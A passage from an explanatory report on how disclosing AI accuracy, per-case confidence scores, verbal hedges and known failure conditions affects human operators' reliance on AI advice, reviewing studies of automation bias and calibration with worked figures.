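| Counted as rejecting right AI advice (easier rounds) | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The first two rows combine AI and human advisers and use the switching rates in the paper's text, which average 6.5% for cadets and 11.6% for the public. The paper's descriptive tables give rates about twice as high, 14% and 23%, but don't report them separately for the two descriptions. In both sets of figures, cadets changed their answers roughly 60% as often as the public did.

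The cadets were almost twice as likely to switch when they believed the adviser was fully tested, while the matched members of the public switched at nearly the same rate under both descriptions. In the full sample of 9,000, Horowitz and Kahn found that describing an AI as fully tested raised switching to its answer by only 1.7 percentage points.

Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' behaviour as a sign of well-calibrated trust. However, they assigned right and wrong advice at random regardless of how the adviser was described, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. The cadets could not have known this, and preferring a tested aid is sensible. But the result shows that they responded to a claim about a system, not that the claim helped them decide. The paper's error rates combine the two descriptions, so they don't show whether the disclosure changed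 the number of commission errors.

The error rates of 3.9% and 9.0% appear to be shares of all easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. A separate regression, limited to rounds with wrong advice, gives predicted rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. These are better estimates of how often people followed wrong advice when they received it, and cadets still did so less than half as often as the public.

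The figure for rejecting right advice is harder to defend. For the public it is 45.1%, or 718 of 1,592 rounds. If the AI was right in half of those rounds, about 796, then people "rejected" its advice in nine out of ten of them. But with only two possible answers, a person can reject right advice only after first giving the wrong answer, and nine in ten first answers are very unlikely to have been wrong. The count probably includes people who were right from the start and had nothing to change. If so, it is a poor measure of algorithm aversion and can't support the paper's conclusion that cadets were as reluctant as the public to accept good advice.

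### Whether training explains the difference

West Point teaches all its cadets about military technology and the responsible use of AI. Kahn and colleagues suggest that this education made the cadets less prone to automation bias, though they acknowledge that their data can't prove it. The cadets differed from the public in many other ways. They had chosen a military career and could expect to use such systems in combat. They all attended one American institution, while the public sample came from nine countries. Men made up 72% of the cadets and 43% of the public sample.

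The surveys were also three years apart, and chatbots came into wide use in between. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little because recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology. Their argument is reasonable for a person's first answer, but not for how the person responds to advice from "an AI algorithm".

Skill at the task is a more serious rival explanation. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, about the same as guessing. The practice rounds had no time limit, so many members of the public presumably did not understand the task or did not try very hard. People who are guessing lose nothing by taking advice, and they may not pay much attention to how well tested the adviser is.

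Horowitz and Kahn found a similar pattern among the general public. People with the best practice scores switched to the answer of a tested AI about 20% of the time, and to that of an untested AI about 16% of the time. People with low practice scores switched about equally often for both. Skill at the task, even without special training, may therefore explain part of the cadets' behaviour.

The cadets' advantage remains after the regression on wrong advice adjusts for practice scores, which suggests that some other difference between the groups contributes to it. But five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill, so the adjustment probably removes only part of skill's influence.

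The regression also adjusts for people's knowledge of AI, experience with it and exposure to it, but a combined measure of these did not predict who followed wrong advice. This counts against the theory that learning about AI protected the cadets, although general military training in decision-making could still have done so. In the larger survey, switching did vary with AI background. The predicted rate was 20% among people with the least background, 25% in the middle and 16% among those with the most. To test the theory directly, researchers could randomly assign some cadets to take an AI course before the experiment and others to take it afterwards.

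### How a high figure can increase commission errors

An overall accuracy figure doesn't show which recommendations are wrong, so a high one can make operators more willing to follow the wrong ones too. In Rechkemmer and Yin's study, among people whose model was right on 55% of the first 20 dates, stating an accuracy of 90% instead of 60% raised switching to the model's answer by 5.5 percentage points. Participants were right 53.6% of the time on their own, so if their mistakes were independent of the model's, the model was right in about 51 of every 100 disagreements. In those 100 disagreements, the 5.5 extra switches would correct about 2.8 mistakes and introduce 2.7.

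Suppose the model really is right 90% of the time and the operator 75%. The model would then be right in three-quarters of disagreements, and the same 5.5 switches would correct 4.1 mistakes and introduce 1.4. Commission errors rise in both cases, but in the second the operator makes better decisions overall. The danger is therefore greatest when the stated figure is too high for the cases the operator sees. Even an honestly reported figure can be too high because, as Rechkemmer and Yin note, the same model can have quite different accuracies on different test sets.

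Stating even a low accuracy may make a system more credible. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018), people tried to detect deception with a machine's help. They accepted its predictions more often when told it was 50% accurate than when told nothing about its accuracy. Explaining the 50% as a frequency removed almost all of this effect. Yin and colleagues, however, found no clear difference between stating 60% accuracy and stating nothing, and in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), guidelines and an accuracy statement did not significantly increase trust in the machine's predictions.

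The effort account predicts that a high accuracy figure gives operators less reason to check the system's recommendations. If so, even a correct figure can increase automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review in which Lyell and Coiera reported that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. That finding concerns accuracy that people experienced, but a stated figure could have the same effect from the first day.

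## Showing confidence with each recommendation

A confidence score is a system's estimate of the probability that a given recommendation is correct. It can be high for one scan and low for the next, so unlike an overall accuracy figure, it could help operators pick out which recommendations to doubt. How well this works depends on how the score is calculated and what the operator can do when it is low.

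### How a system produces a score

Many recommenders are classifiers, which first compute a raw number for each possible answer. Suppose a program reading a scan computes 4 for "cyst", 2 for "benign tumour" and 1 for "cancer". The softmax formula converts these into probabilities by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each number, then dividing each result by the sum of the results. The probabilities are 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%, so the program recommends "cyst" with 84% confidence.

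Nothing in this arithmetic ensures that such recommendations are right 84% of the time. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that the probabilities from modern networks had become less accurate even as the networks made fewer mistakes. The usual fault is overconfidence. A simple repair, temperature scaling, divides every raw number *z* by the same constant *T* before the softmax step, so that the probability of answer *i* becomes:

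*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*)

Developers choose *T* using cases with known answers. As *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) explains, the best value is usually above 1, because networks are often overconfident. With *T* at 2, confidence in "cyst" drops from 84% to 63%, but "cyst" is still the top answer, so the operator gets the same recommendation.

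A language model writes its answer piece by piece, so it doesn't produce a single probability for the whole answer. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes three ways to get a confidence score. Developers can combine the probabilities the model assigned to the words it wrote, ask the model to state its confidence, or ask the same question several times and measure how much the answers agree. Word probabilities can mislead, because a model may split the probability between two synonyms that state the same fact.

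### Calibrated confidence

Confidence is calibrated when scores match observed accuracy, so that recommendations marked 80% are right 80% of the time. The standard measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, developers sort past recommendations into groups with similar scores and find the gap between average score and actual accuracy in each group. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

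ECE = Σ (*nₘ*/*n*) × |accuracy*ₘ* − confidence*ₘ*|

Here *nₘ* is the number of recommendations in group *m* and *n* is the total. An invented system with 100 recommendations shows the steps:

| Score shown | Recommendations | Right | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Gap × share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 11 | 55% | 5 | 1 |
| 70% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 10 | 2 |
| 80% | 20 | 14 | 70% | 10 | 2 |
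| 95% | 40 | 34 | 85% | 10 | 4 |
| **All** | **100** | **71** | **71%** | | **ECE = 9 points** |

A useful score also has to be higher for right recommendations than for wrong ones, and a low ECE does not guarantee this. If this system showed "71%" beside every recommendation, its ECE would be zero, but the operator would learn only the system's overall accuracy. Researchers often measure how well scores separate right from wrong recommendations with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right recommendation has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every right recommendation has a higher score than every wrong one.

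Improving the calibration of confidence scores can leave them no better at separating correct answers from mistakes. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) examined a puzzle task in which a person describes a piece and an AI model has to pick it out. The model, GPT-4.1, chose correctly 53% of the time, but its word probabilities implied an average confidence of 97%. Temperature scaling brought the scores much closer to the model's actual accuracy on average, cutting the ECE from 44 points to 16, but they were no better at identifying the mistakes (the AUROC went from 0.64 to 0.62).

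### When a score can improve decisions

Operators are meant to use a confidence score to follow recommendations when the system is more likely to be right than they are, and to decide for themselves otherwise. This works better than following every recommendation only if the score tends to be higher for right recommendations than for wrong ones and, as with the error boundary, the operator is more accurate than the system when the score is low.

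By making the best use of the score, operators can raise accuracy above what they would get by following every recommendation by Σ *wₘ* × max(*hₘ* − *qₘ*, 0), where *wₘ* is the share of cases in score group *m*, *qₘ* is the system's accuracy in that group and *hₘ* is the operator's. In the table above, an operator who is right 65% of the time in every group gains two percentage points by deciding alone when the score is 60%, and one more by doing so when it is 70%, which raises accuracy from 71% to 74%. An operator who is right only half the time gains nothing from any score, however well calibrated.

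Overconfident scores reduce the gain. An operator with 65% accuracy who took the scores at face value would follow the recommendations marked 70%, even though those are right only 60% of the time. The operator's overall accuracy would then be 73%.

In an early study, *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006), 30 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. A neural-network aid helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw continually updated information about its confidence. Those who saw the updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

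Both groups received a disclosure, so the experiment directly compared an overall figure with a case-by-case one, and it measured stalls instead of opinions. The pilots with updated confidence were also more likely to reverse their first response to icing when it did not work, which is probably part of the reason the scores helped. These pilots could feel how the aircraft was behaving, so they had other evidence to act on when the aid's confidence was low.

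In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 online workers to predict from census details whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice cases, each worker judged 40 people, each time making a prediction and then choosing between it and the model's. Some also saw a well-calibrated confidence score for the model, in the form "correct N times out of 10" on similar individuals.

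Showing the model's confidence scores had the intended effect, at least on how much workers relied on the model. Without scores, workers switched to the model about equally often whatever its confidence. With scores, they switched much more often when confidence was above 80%, and seemingly a little less often when it was below 60%. This held even for workers who had to hand over the decision without seeing the model's prediction.

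Yet showing confidence did not improve final accuracy. On their own, the workers were right 65% of the time and the model 75%. The model was more accurate than the workers at every confidence level, though by less when its confidence was low. Cases that were hard for the model were also hard for people, so the workers gained nothing by rejecting its low-confidence predictions. When its confidence was high, the workers mostly agreed with it already and had few mistakes to correct.

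Zhang and colleagues tried to give some workers an advantage by showing them marital status, the most informative detail, and withholding it from the model. This made no significant difference either, perhaps because the model lost only one percentage point of accuracy without it. The study had nine people in each of eight conditions, so it could also have missed a modest benefit.

Experts may have the knowledge those workers lacked, but they still need confidence scores that are reliable when they and the system disagree. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) recorded 23 experienced quiz players in teams, each with two AI teammates that supplied answers, confidence scores and explanations. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One AI answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other gave the right answer, nitrogen, with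 87%.

When players and AI disagreed, decisions that teams based on the confidence score were right 52.3% of the time, barely better than chance, though these made up only 2.2% of the decisions that Gor and colleagues classified. Teams more often considered whether the two AIs agreed, and their accuracy rose from 42.8% before they saw the AI answers to 81.7% afterwards. A score's AUROC across all cases can therefore overstate its usefulness to operators, since they would have got many of the high-scoring answers right anyway.

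### Following a high score and being wrong

Even when scores are calibrated, an operator who sensibly follows every recommendation marked 75% will be wrong in a quarter of those cases. This matters for interpreting the experiment in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (Spain and Bliss, 2009), in which 41 students saw simulated radar images for one second each. An aid then gave a 25%, 50% or 75% chance that the image contained a target, and targets were present in exactly those proportions. With clear images, students falsely reported a target in 36% of empty images without the aid, and in 63% when the aid gave a 75% chance. Spain and Bliss interpreted this increase as a form of automation bias.

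That reading is too harsh, because a student who could make out nothing in the image would do best to answer "target" every time the aid showed 75%, even though this would raise a false alarm on every empty image in those trials. When the aid showed 50%, which added no information, students gave false alarms on 40% of empty images, close to their rate without the aid.

People interpreted the same score differently depending on what they had heard about the aid, which is harder to justify. Spain and Bliss told some students that the aid was highly advanced and others that it was obsolete. When images were poor and the score was 50%, students reported targets in 15.7 of 24 images with the "advanced" aid and 12.8 with the "obsolete" one.

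### Whether people notice better calibration

People may respond very little to calibration, even though developers put a lot of work into it. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) tested this with two tasks in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* In one, 150 people saw rain forecasts and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people acted as loan officers and could revise their decisions after seeing the predicted chance of repayment. Everyone worked through 20 cases and learned the outcome of each.

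Calibration cut the expected calibration error from 8.9 points to 0.8 for rain and from 6.4 to 0.6 for loans. It had almost no effect on how closely people's decisions tracked the displayed probabilities, and no significant effect on the trust they reported. However, the original scores were not very badly calibrated, and an average error of nine points is hard to spot in 20 cases. The result doesn't show that people would respond the same way to a model that is 97% confident and right half the time.

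Nizri and colleagues had more success with a correction from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people treat risk. On this account, people act as if high probabilities were lower than they are and low ones higher. A common formula for the perceived probability is:

*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ)

At the researchers' γ of 0.71, people treat a displayed 90% as if it were about 79%. A display would have to show about 97% for people to act as if it were 90%. When the researchers exaggerated the calibrated probabilities this way, decisions tracked the displayed numbers more closely than with calibration alone.

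This probably does not amount to better decisions. The study mainly measured correlation and trust, not the quality of the choices, and exaggeration can strengthen a correlation by itself because it spreads the displayed numbers towards 0% and 100%. The exaggerated scores are also no longer calibrated. An operator who kept records would find that recommendations marked 97% were right only 90% of the time, and might reasonably stop believing the display.

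Operators also have to judge their own chances of being right, and they can misjudge them badly. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the probability that images of white blood cells showed cancer. Almost half of their estimates were 10% or lower, or 90% or higher, although they classified only about 70% of the cells correctly. They then practised with predictions from a network that was 94% accurate before working alone again.

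The network's original scores were too cautious for its accuracy. Novices who practised with these scores became better calibrated, and their calibration error (a different measure from ECE) fell from 0.063 to 0.041. Those who saw properly calibrated scores, which were mostly close to 0% or 100%, did not improve. The cautious scores apparently taught people to be less extreme in general, since their accuracy rose no more than that of the other groups. The experiment tested people after the AI was gone, so it does not support showing cautious scores to someone deciding whether to follow a recommendation.

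### Learning to correct a bad score

Operators who use a system every day might learn to discount its overconfidence without developers' help. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested this with 200 people. Participants watched moving dots for a second and saw an AI's statement of which colour had more dots, along with a confidence score, then judged whether the AI was right. The two colours had equal numbers of dots and the AI was "right" in half the trials, so people could succeed only by working out what the scores meant.

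Each person saw one kind of score for 50 trials. When scores were reversed, higher confidence meant the AI was more likely to be wrong.

| Type of score | Correct judgements, trials 1–10 | Correct judgements, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People quickly learned to correct for an AI's overconfidence or underconfidence. With the overconfident AI, they accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first and 19% by the end. Reversed confidence scores were much harder to correct for, and 44% of people in that group never got clearly above chance, compared with under 15% in each of the other groups. Most people seem to start out believing that higher confidence means greater accuracy, and some keep believing it even when every trial is evidence against it.

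Participants had close to ideal conditions for learning. Someone who knew exactly how the scores worked could have judged the AI correctly 97% of the time, whereas the scores in the puzzle and quiz studies hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones in the cases that mattered. Participants also found out immediately after each judgement whether the AI had been right. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when feedback is late or missing.

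Many operators learn late, or never, whether a recommendation was right. A radiologist who clears a scan may not hear for a year, if ever, that the patient had cancer. Feedback can also depend on the decision, as when a technician replaces a valve on a system's advice and never finds out whether the old one was faulty. What operators learn can also go out of date. If an update removed a program's overconfidence, experienced users would go on discounting confidence scores that had become accurate.

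### Marking the doubtful parts of an answer

A language model's answer may contain several claims, some much less reliable than others, and a single confidence score hides the difference. Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether marking confidence in finer detail helps. They gave 192 people without medical jobs eight hard medical questions, with answers from GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly small model. Four answers were right and four were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding whether to accept each answer.

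One group was shown no information about uncertainty. The other groups saw it as a bar for the whole answer, a diagram with a number for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on individual words.

| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the AI | Final answer correct | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.4% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Each reasoning step | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
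| Each word | 73.0% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

None of the displays improved accuracy. Shading individual words made people agree with the AI about six percentage points more often, whether its answer was right or wrong. Perhaps seeing a few words in red made people think the rest had been checked.

More worryingly, participants who saw the reasoning steps clicked on links for 32% of questions, against 56% in the group with no uncertainty display, and they also searched the web less. One explained that the tool had already summarised the key information. Participants had apparently treated a disclosure meant to encourage checking as a substitute for it, which is close to the definition of automation bias, though they did not agree with wrong answers more often.

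The experiment can't isolate the effect of how finely the answers were marked, because each level used its own kind of display, and the word shading also drew on a different source of uncertainty than the other two. The model's uncertainty estimates may also have been poor. Villavicencio and colleagues chose not to select answers for the quality of these estimates, because they wanted to reproduce what users of such tools see.

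### Uncertainty in words

Language models can also express doubt in the wording of an answer, which strongly affects whether people rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". But more confident wording didn't always increase reliance. People relied on 52% of answers that began "I'm pretty sure it's", compared with 68% of those that began "I would answer it's", which makes no claim to certainty. The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences mean little.

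Such sensitivity would be useful if models hedged mainly when they were wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that language models hedged only 24.7% of their wrong answers, compared with 11.1% of their right ones. A reader who used hedges to tell right answers from wrong ones would do little better than chance (AUROC 0.56). Answers without a hedge were still wrong 40.2% of the time.

The puzzle study by Poelitz and colleagues shows how much the effect of hedging depends on which choices are hedged. The researchers asked 210 people to read recorded exchanges and decide whether to accept the AI's choice of piece, which was right 36% of the time. One group read the AI's original messages. A second also read a precise description of the chosen piece. Two more groups read that description with hedges added. For one, the researchers used the answer key to hedge about half of the wrong choices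 and none of the right ones. For the other, they added a hedge whenever the model's uncertainty passed a threshold.

| What the person read | Accepted right choices | Accepted wrong choices |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| Message with description | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Description, hedges placed with the answer key | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| Description, hedges from the model's uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% |

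Hedges placed using the answer key cut acceptance of wrong choices by about 21 points while barely reducing acceptance of right ones, which is what disclosure should do. No real system can hedge this way, because it would need the correct answers in advance. Hedges based on the model's own uncertainty lowered acceptance of right choices by 18 points and of wrong choices by seven. With 42 people in each group, neither drop was statistically significant, but the pattern makes sense. 69% of these hedges fell on wrong choices, compared with the 64% expected from random placement, so they were barely better placed than random ones.

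Such hedges work much like a general warning, so they would do more harm with a more accurate model. In the study, where the model was right 36% of the time, people made appropriate decisions about 56% of the time with the description alone and 54% with the model's own hedges added. If the model were right 80% of the time and people accepted its right and wrong choices at the same rates as in the study, those figures would be 71% and 58%.

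## Describing the conditions in which the system fails

A system's own estimate of its uncertainty is often a poor guide to its mistakes, but developers can also look for patterns in the mistakes it made during testing. If a program for reading chest X-rays did badly on images from portable machines, the hospital can warn its radiologists. In the earlier example of the two diagnoses, knowing the error boundary raised the share of right decisions from 86% to 91%, but someone would first have to find that boundary.

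Operators need descriptions of known failures because they have to use the system until it is repaired, and repair is often slow. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, explain that fixing one failure in a neural network can cause others, and that the extra training cases may be expensive or hard to find.

### Finding the boundary

The simplest way for developers to find the conditions in which a system fails is to divide the test cases by features that might matter, such as the patient's age or the make of scanner, and measure its accuracy in each subgroup. Some tools search many subgroups automatically, and others collect reports of failures from large numbers of people.

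A wide search will also find weaknesses that aren't there. If a system is right 90% of the time in every condition, it will still, by chance, be right in 75% of cases or fewer in about 4% of subgroups of 20 cases. Developers who search 100 such subgroups can expect about four false alarms, so they need to check each apparent weakness on new cases before warning anyone.

Subgroup testing can only find weaknesses that follow features someone thought to record. Clustering starts from the cases themselves. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, first convert each image or question into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar cases get similar numbers. They treat the numbers, together with the AI's answer, as a position *x* in a space with many dimensions. An algorithm then looks for regions in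 which people ought to change how they use the AI. A case belongs to a region if:

‖*w* ∘ (*x* − *c*)‖ < *γ*

Here *c* is the centre of the region and *γ* its radius. The weights *w* stretch or shrink each dimension, so differences that don't matter need not affect which cases fall in the region. The algorithm favours regions where one action, either using the AI's answer or ignoring it, is best for most cases. It also accounts for how well people do on the same cases without the AI.

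A region found this way is only a set of coordinates, so a language model is used to describe it in words. The model reads captions for 15 cases inside the region and five outside, then writes a description. A program finds cases outside the region that fit the description and cases inside that don't, and the language model revises the description. In one example, the region contained night-time highways without cars. The first description didn't mention the absence of cars, because the captions mentioned cars only when there were some. The program then found a busy city street at night that fit the description but was outside the region, and later versions specified a road without congestion.

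Developers can also train a second model to predict the first one's mistakes. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, did this for a model that judged from census details whether Californians earned more than $80,000 a year. The first model was right 80% of the time. The second was a decision tree, which sorts people into groups through yes-or-no questions about details such as age and working hours. A person could in principle read each path through the tree as a rule, but this tree had 517 nodes. It was right only 66% of the time about whether the first model had made a mistake, while guessing would presumably score 50%.

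If the tree was equally good at recognising right and wrong predictions, then of every 100 predictions it would flag about 13 of the 20 wrong ones and 27 of the 80 right ones. The first model would be right in 67% of the flagged cases and 89% of the others. An operator who was right in 75% of the flagged cases would do a little better by deciding them without the model, and one who was right in 65% would do worse.

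Even the 66% figure may overstate the tree's performance. Behzad and colleagues trained the tree on the same cases as the first model, which was right on 90% of them. A model's mistakes on its training cases may follow a different pattern from its mistakes on new ones. Mozannar and colleagues avoided this problem by assuming test cases that were not in the AI's training data.

### From a boundary to a sentence

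Cabrera and colleagues recommend that a description of a system's behaviour give operators something to act on, be short enough to remember, and cover failures that are common or serious. An invented example for a program that reads electrocardiograms is: "When the patient has a pacemaker, this program gets four in ten rhythm diagnoses wrong, so read the trace before you look at its answer." The doctor can check for a pacemaker and knows what to do if there is one. Thirty such sentences would probably work less well than three, because people who constantly see warnings begin to ignore them.

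Some error boundaries are much easier to learn than others. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) highlights two relevant properties. A boundary is parsimonious if it takes few conditions to state, and stochastic if the system sometimes succeeds where the boundary predicts failure or fails where it predicts success.

The researchers tested both properties in a game. Online workers decided whether objects on an assembly line were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice. They could also press a button that gave the correct answer but earned them nothing. The rule for what counted as defective was random, so workers could make money only by learning when Marvin failed. Each version of the game had 25 workers, and the researchers discarded the lowest-scoring quarter.

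Workers did better when Marvin failed on one kind of object, such as red squares, than on two kinds, such as red squares and small circles. They did worse when the objects had more features. In one game, Marvin failed on every small circle. The worker learned to reject its advice on small red circles, then on small blue ones, and realised only after about 45 objects that colour did not matter. The worker could have been told this in one sentence at the start, although the experiment did not test written descriptions.

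Stochastic boundaries were harder for workers. They still improved when Marvin was wrong about 70% or 85% of the objects inside the failure zone, provided it was always right outside the zone. When it was wrong about 85% of objects inside and 15% outside, only around half of the workers chose the best action, and they barely improved. The payments may explain some of this. Accepting Marvin's advice outside the zone earned an average of one cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), compared with four when Marvin was always right there, so workers lost very little by playing safe with the button.

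Bansal and colleagues conclude that developers should sometimes choose a slightly less accurate model if its failures are easier to learn. That seems sensible, but one game with coloured shapes is weak evidence for it. *Navigating AI Errors*, a conference paper from July 2026, still reports that little research compares patterns of error.

### How admitting a limit can raise trust

Telling people why a system might fail can make them trust it more. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which university students looked at slides of terrain and decided whether a camouflaged soldier was present, with help from an automated aid. The students trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. The explanation increased their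 trust in the aid and their reliance on it, even when the aid did not deserve their trust.

This is probably because an unexplained mistake could happen again anywhere, whereas a mistake with a known cause seems confined to cases where that cause is present, so the operator feels able to trust the system in all the others. Suppose an aid makes ten mistakes in 100 images, and operators learn that it struggles with the 20 images in heavy shadow. If all ten mistakes are in shadow, the aid made none on the other 80 images, and the extra trust is justified. If only five are in shadow, an operator who stops checking the other 80 will miss five mistakes.

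The explanation "it struggles with shadow" is true in both of these situations, so operators can't tell them apart from the explanation alone. They also need to know what share of the system's known mistakes it covers.

Understanding a system can also make people less careful with it. In *From Use to Oversight*, 48 people wrote cover letters with an AI assistant that occasionally suggested ungrammatical text. Some had read about how the assistant worked, and others had read about what it did. The first group understood the assistant better and found it more usable, but their letters contained more grammatical errors.

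### Correcting failures and relying on strengths

A description of failures can therefore help operators catch more mistakes where the system is weak or accept more good advice where it is strong. Cabrera and colleagues looked for both effects in an experiment with 225 online workers and three tasks. For each task, one group worked alone, another saw an AI's answers, and a third saw the answers along with descriptions of the AI's weaknesses.

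The AI's answers were scripted. Each person labelled 30 items, and the AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary ones, two of the five in one category where it was weak, and one of the five in another. In the third group, a sentence giving the AI's accuracy appeared beside each of the ten weak items, so participants never had to recognise the failure conditions themselves. Both groups with the AI were told that it was 90% accurate, although it was right on only 73% of the items they saw.

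| Task | Weak categories | Accuracy on weak items | Accuracy on ordinary items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | Short reviews; reviews with many exclamation marks | No significant differences | Higher in both AI groups than alone |
| Labelling satellite images | Clouds and glaciers; meadows and golf courses | No significant differences | Higher in both AI groups than alone |
| Identifying birds | Two kinds of wren; two kinds of woodpecker | For woodpeckers, lower with the AI's answers only than in either other group | Higher in both AI groups than alone |

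The woodpeckers are the clearest case of people correcting the system. Participants working alone could tell the two species apart, but those who saw the AI's answers without descriptions of its failures deferred to it and did worse. Participants who also saw the descriptions did not show this drop in performance. This is the experiment's best evidence that describing a failure can prevent commission errors.

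The descriptions didn't produce a comparable improvement for the hotel reviews, although they should have been easy to use. A review was either truthful or fake, so where the AI was right 20% of the time, the opposite answer was right 80% of the time. Participants would have been right on 26 of 30 reviews, or 87%, if they had reversed the AI's answer wherever it was weak and followed it on the rest. They actually averaged less than the AI's 73%. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that people didn't know what to do with an AI they knew was probably wrong. An instruction to choose the opposite answer might have helped more than a percentage.

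Cabrera and colleagues found that greater reliance on the AI's strengths was the more consistent effect. On ordinary reviews, the AI's answers alone raised accuracy by about 14 percentage points over working unaided, and answers with descriptions raised it by about 21. The researchers suggest that the AI seemed more dependable once its errors belonged to well-defined categories, which is close to what Dzindolet and colleagues observed. However, participants who saw the descriptions did not report more trust in the AI.

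The evidence for this second effect is weaker than it looks, because the paper reports no significant difference on ordinary items between the two groups that had the AI. Their overall accuracy did not differ significantly either, although for reviews and birds, the people given descriptions were significantly more accurate than those working alone. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit.

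People had little to gain from a description of when the AI fails on satellite images, because they labelled about 90% of the images correctly without help and noticed the AI's mistakes without prompting.

### Rules that a machine found

Cabrera's group chose the AI's weaknesses in advance, whereas Mozannar and colleagues tested descriptions of weaknesses that their algorithm had found in real AI systems. They taught people these descriptions in a short course, which they call onboarding. For each region, or group of similar cases, a person tried an example and learned whether they and the AI had been right. The person then saw the region's description, advice on whether to use the AI there, and more examples. The written description matters because people are poor at working out the pattern themselves. In the previous study by Mozannar's group, only half of the participants described the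 regions accurately, and those who did made better decisions.

For some participants, each later case also appeared with the advice to use or ignore the AI. In one task, people looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs of roads. In the other, they answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model.

| | Traffic lights: correct | Exam questions: correct |
|---|---|---|
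| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with the AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| With the AI and onboarding | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| With the AI, onboarding and advice on each case | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| With the AI and advice on each case | 81.4% | 69.8% |

Onboarding raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 percentage points, the only statistically significant improvement over people simply using the AI. Practice may account for part of the gain. Another group scored 80.4% after a reduced course that had examples and feedback but no descriptions, and that used regions from a different algorithm. The 2.2-point difference between the courses is barely larger than its standard error of about 1.9, so it is unclear whether the descriptions helped.

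On the exam questions, onboarding had no effect. Mozannar and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5's explanations sometimes included a statement that it could not answer, so people already had a cue to be careful. They also mention the 20-point gap between people and the AI. Someone who knows even less about a subject than the AI gains little from learning that the AI is weak at it.

Advice on each case did not help in either task. For exam questions, people who had the advice without onboarding took six seconds longer per question and scored five points lower than people who had only the AI, though the drop in score was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. For traffic lights, people who had both onboarding and advice chose "Use AI" for 66.5% of images, against 25.5% with onboarding alone, and their accuracy fell to roughly the AI's own. They may have deferred to the advice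 as others defer to the AI itself, but this explanation is uncertain because advice without onboarding did not have the same effect.

### Accuracy on similar cases

Behzad and colleagues used their decision tree to show people how well the income model did on "similar individuals". They divided 272 people into five groups. One group worked without the model, and another saw only its predictions. The other three saw the predictions and, respectively, a statement that the model was 80% accurate, a confidence score, and the model's accuracy both overall and on similar people. Everyone did ten practice cases and then 40 for a bonus, and learned after each case whether they had been right.

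The model was wrong in eight of the 40 cases. The researchers chose four errors where the confidence score and the accuracy on similar people were appropriately low, and four where both were misleadingly high. The scores below are group averages. The other columns give the rates that the paper's regressions imply for a person of average age (37) who got eight practice cases right.

| Shown with the prediction | Average score | Followed right predictions | Followed wrong predictions, low figure | Followed wrong predictions, high figure |
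|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79.0% | 93% | 61% | 85% |
| Overall accuracy of 80% | 79.6% | 95% | 69% | 88% |
| Confidence score | 82.5% | 97% | 49% | 94% |
| Accuracy on similar people | 81.5% | 97% | 47% | 91% |

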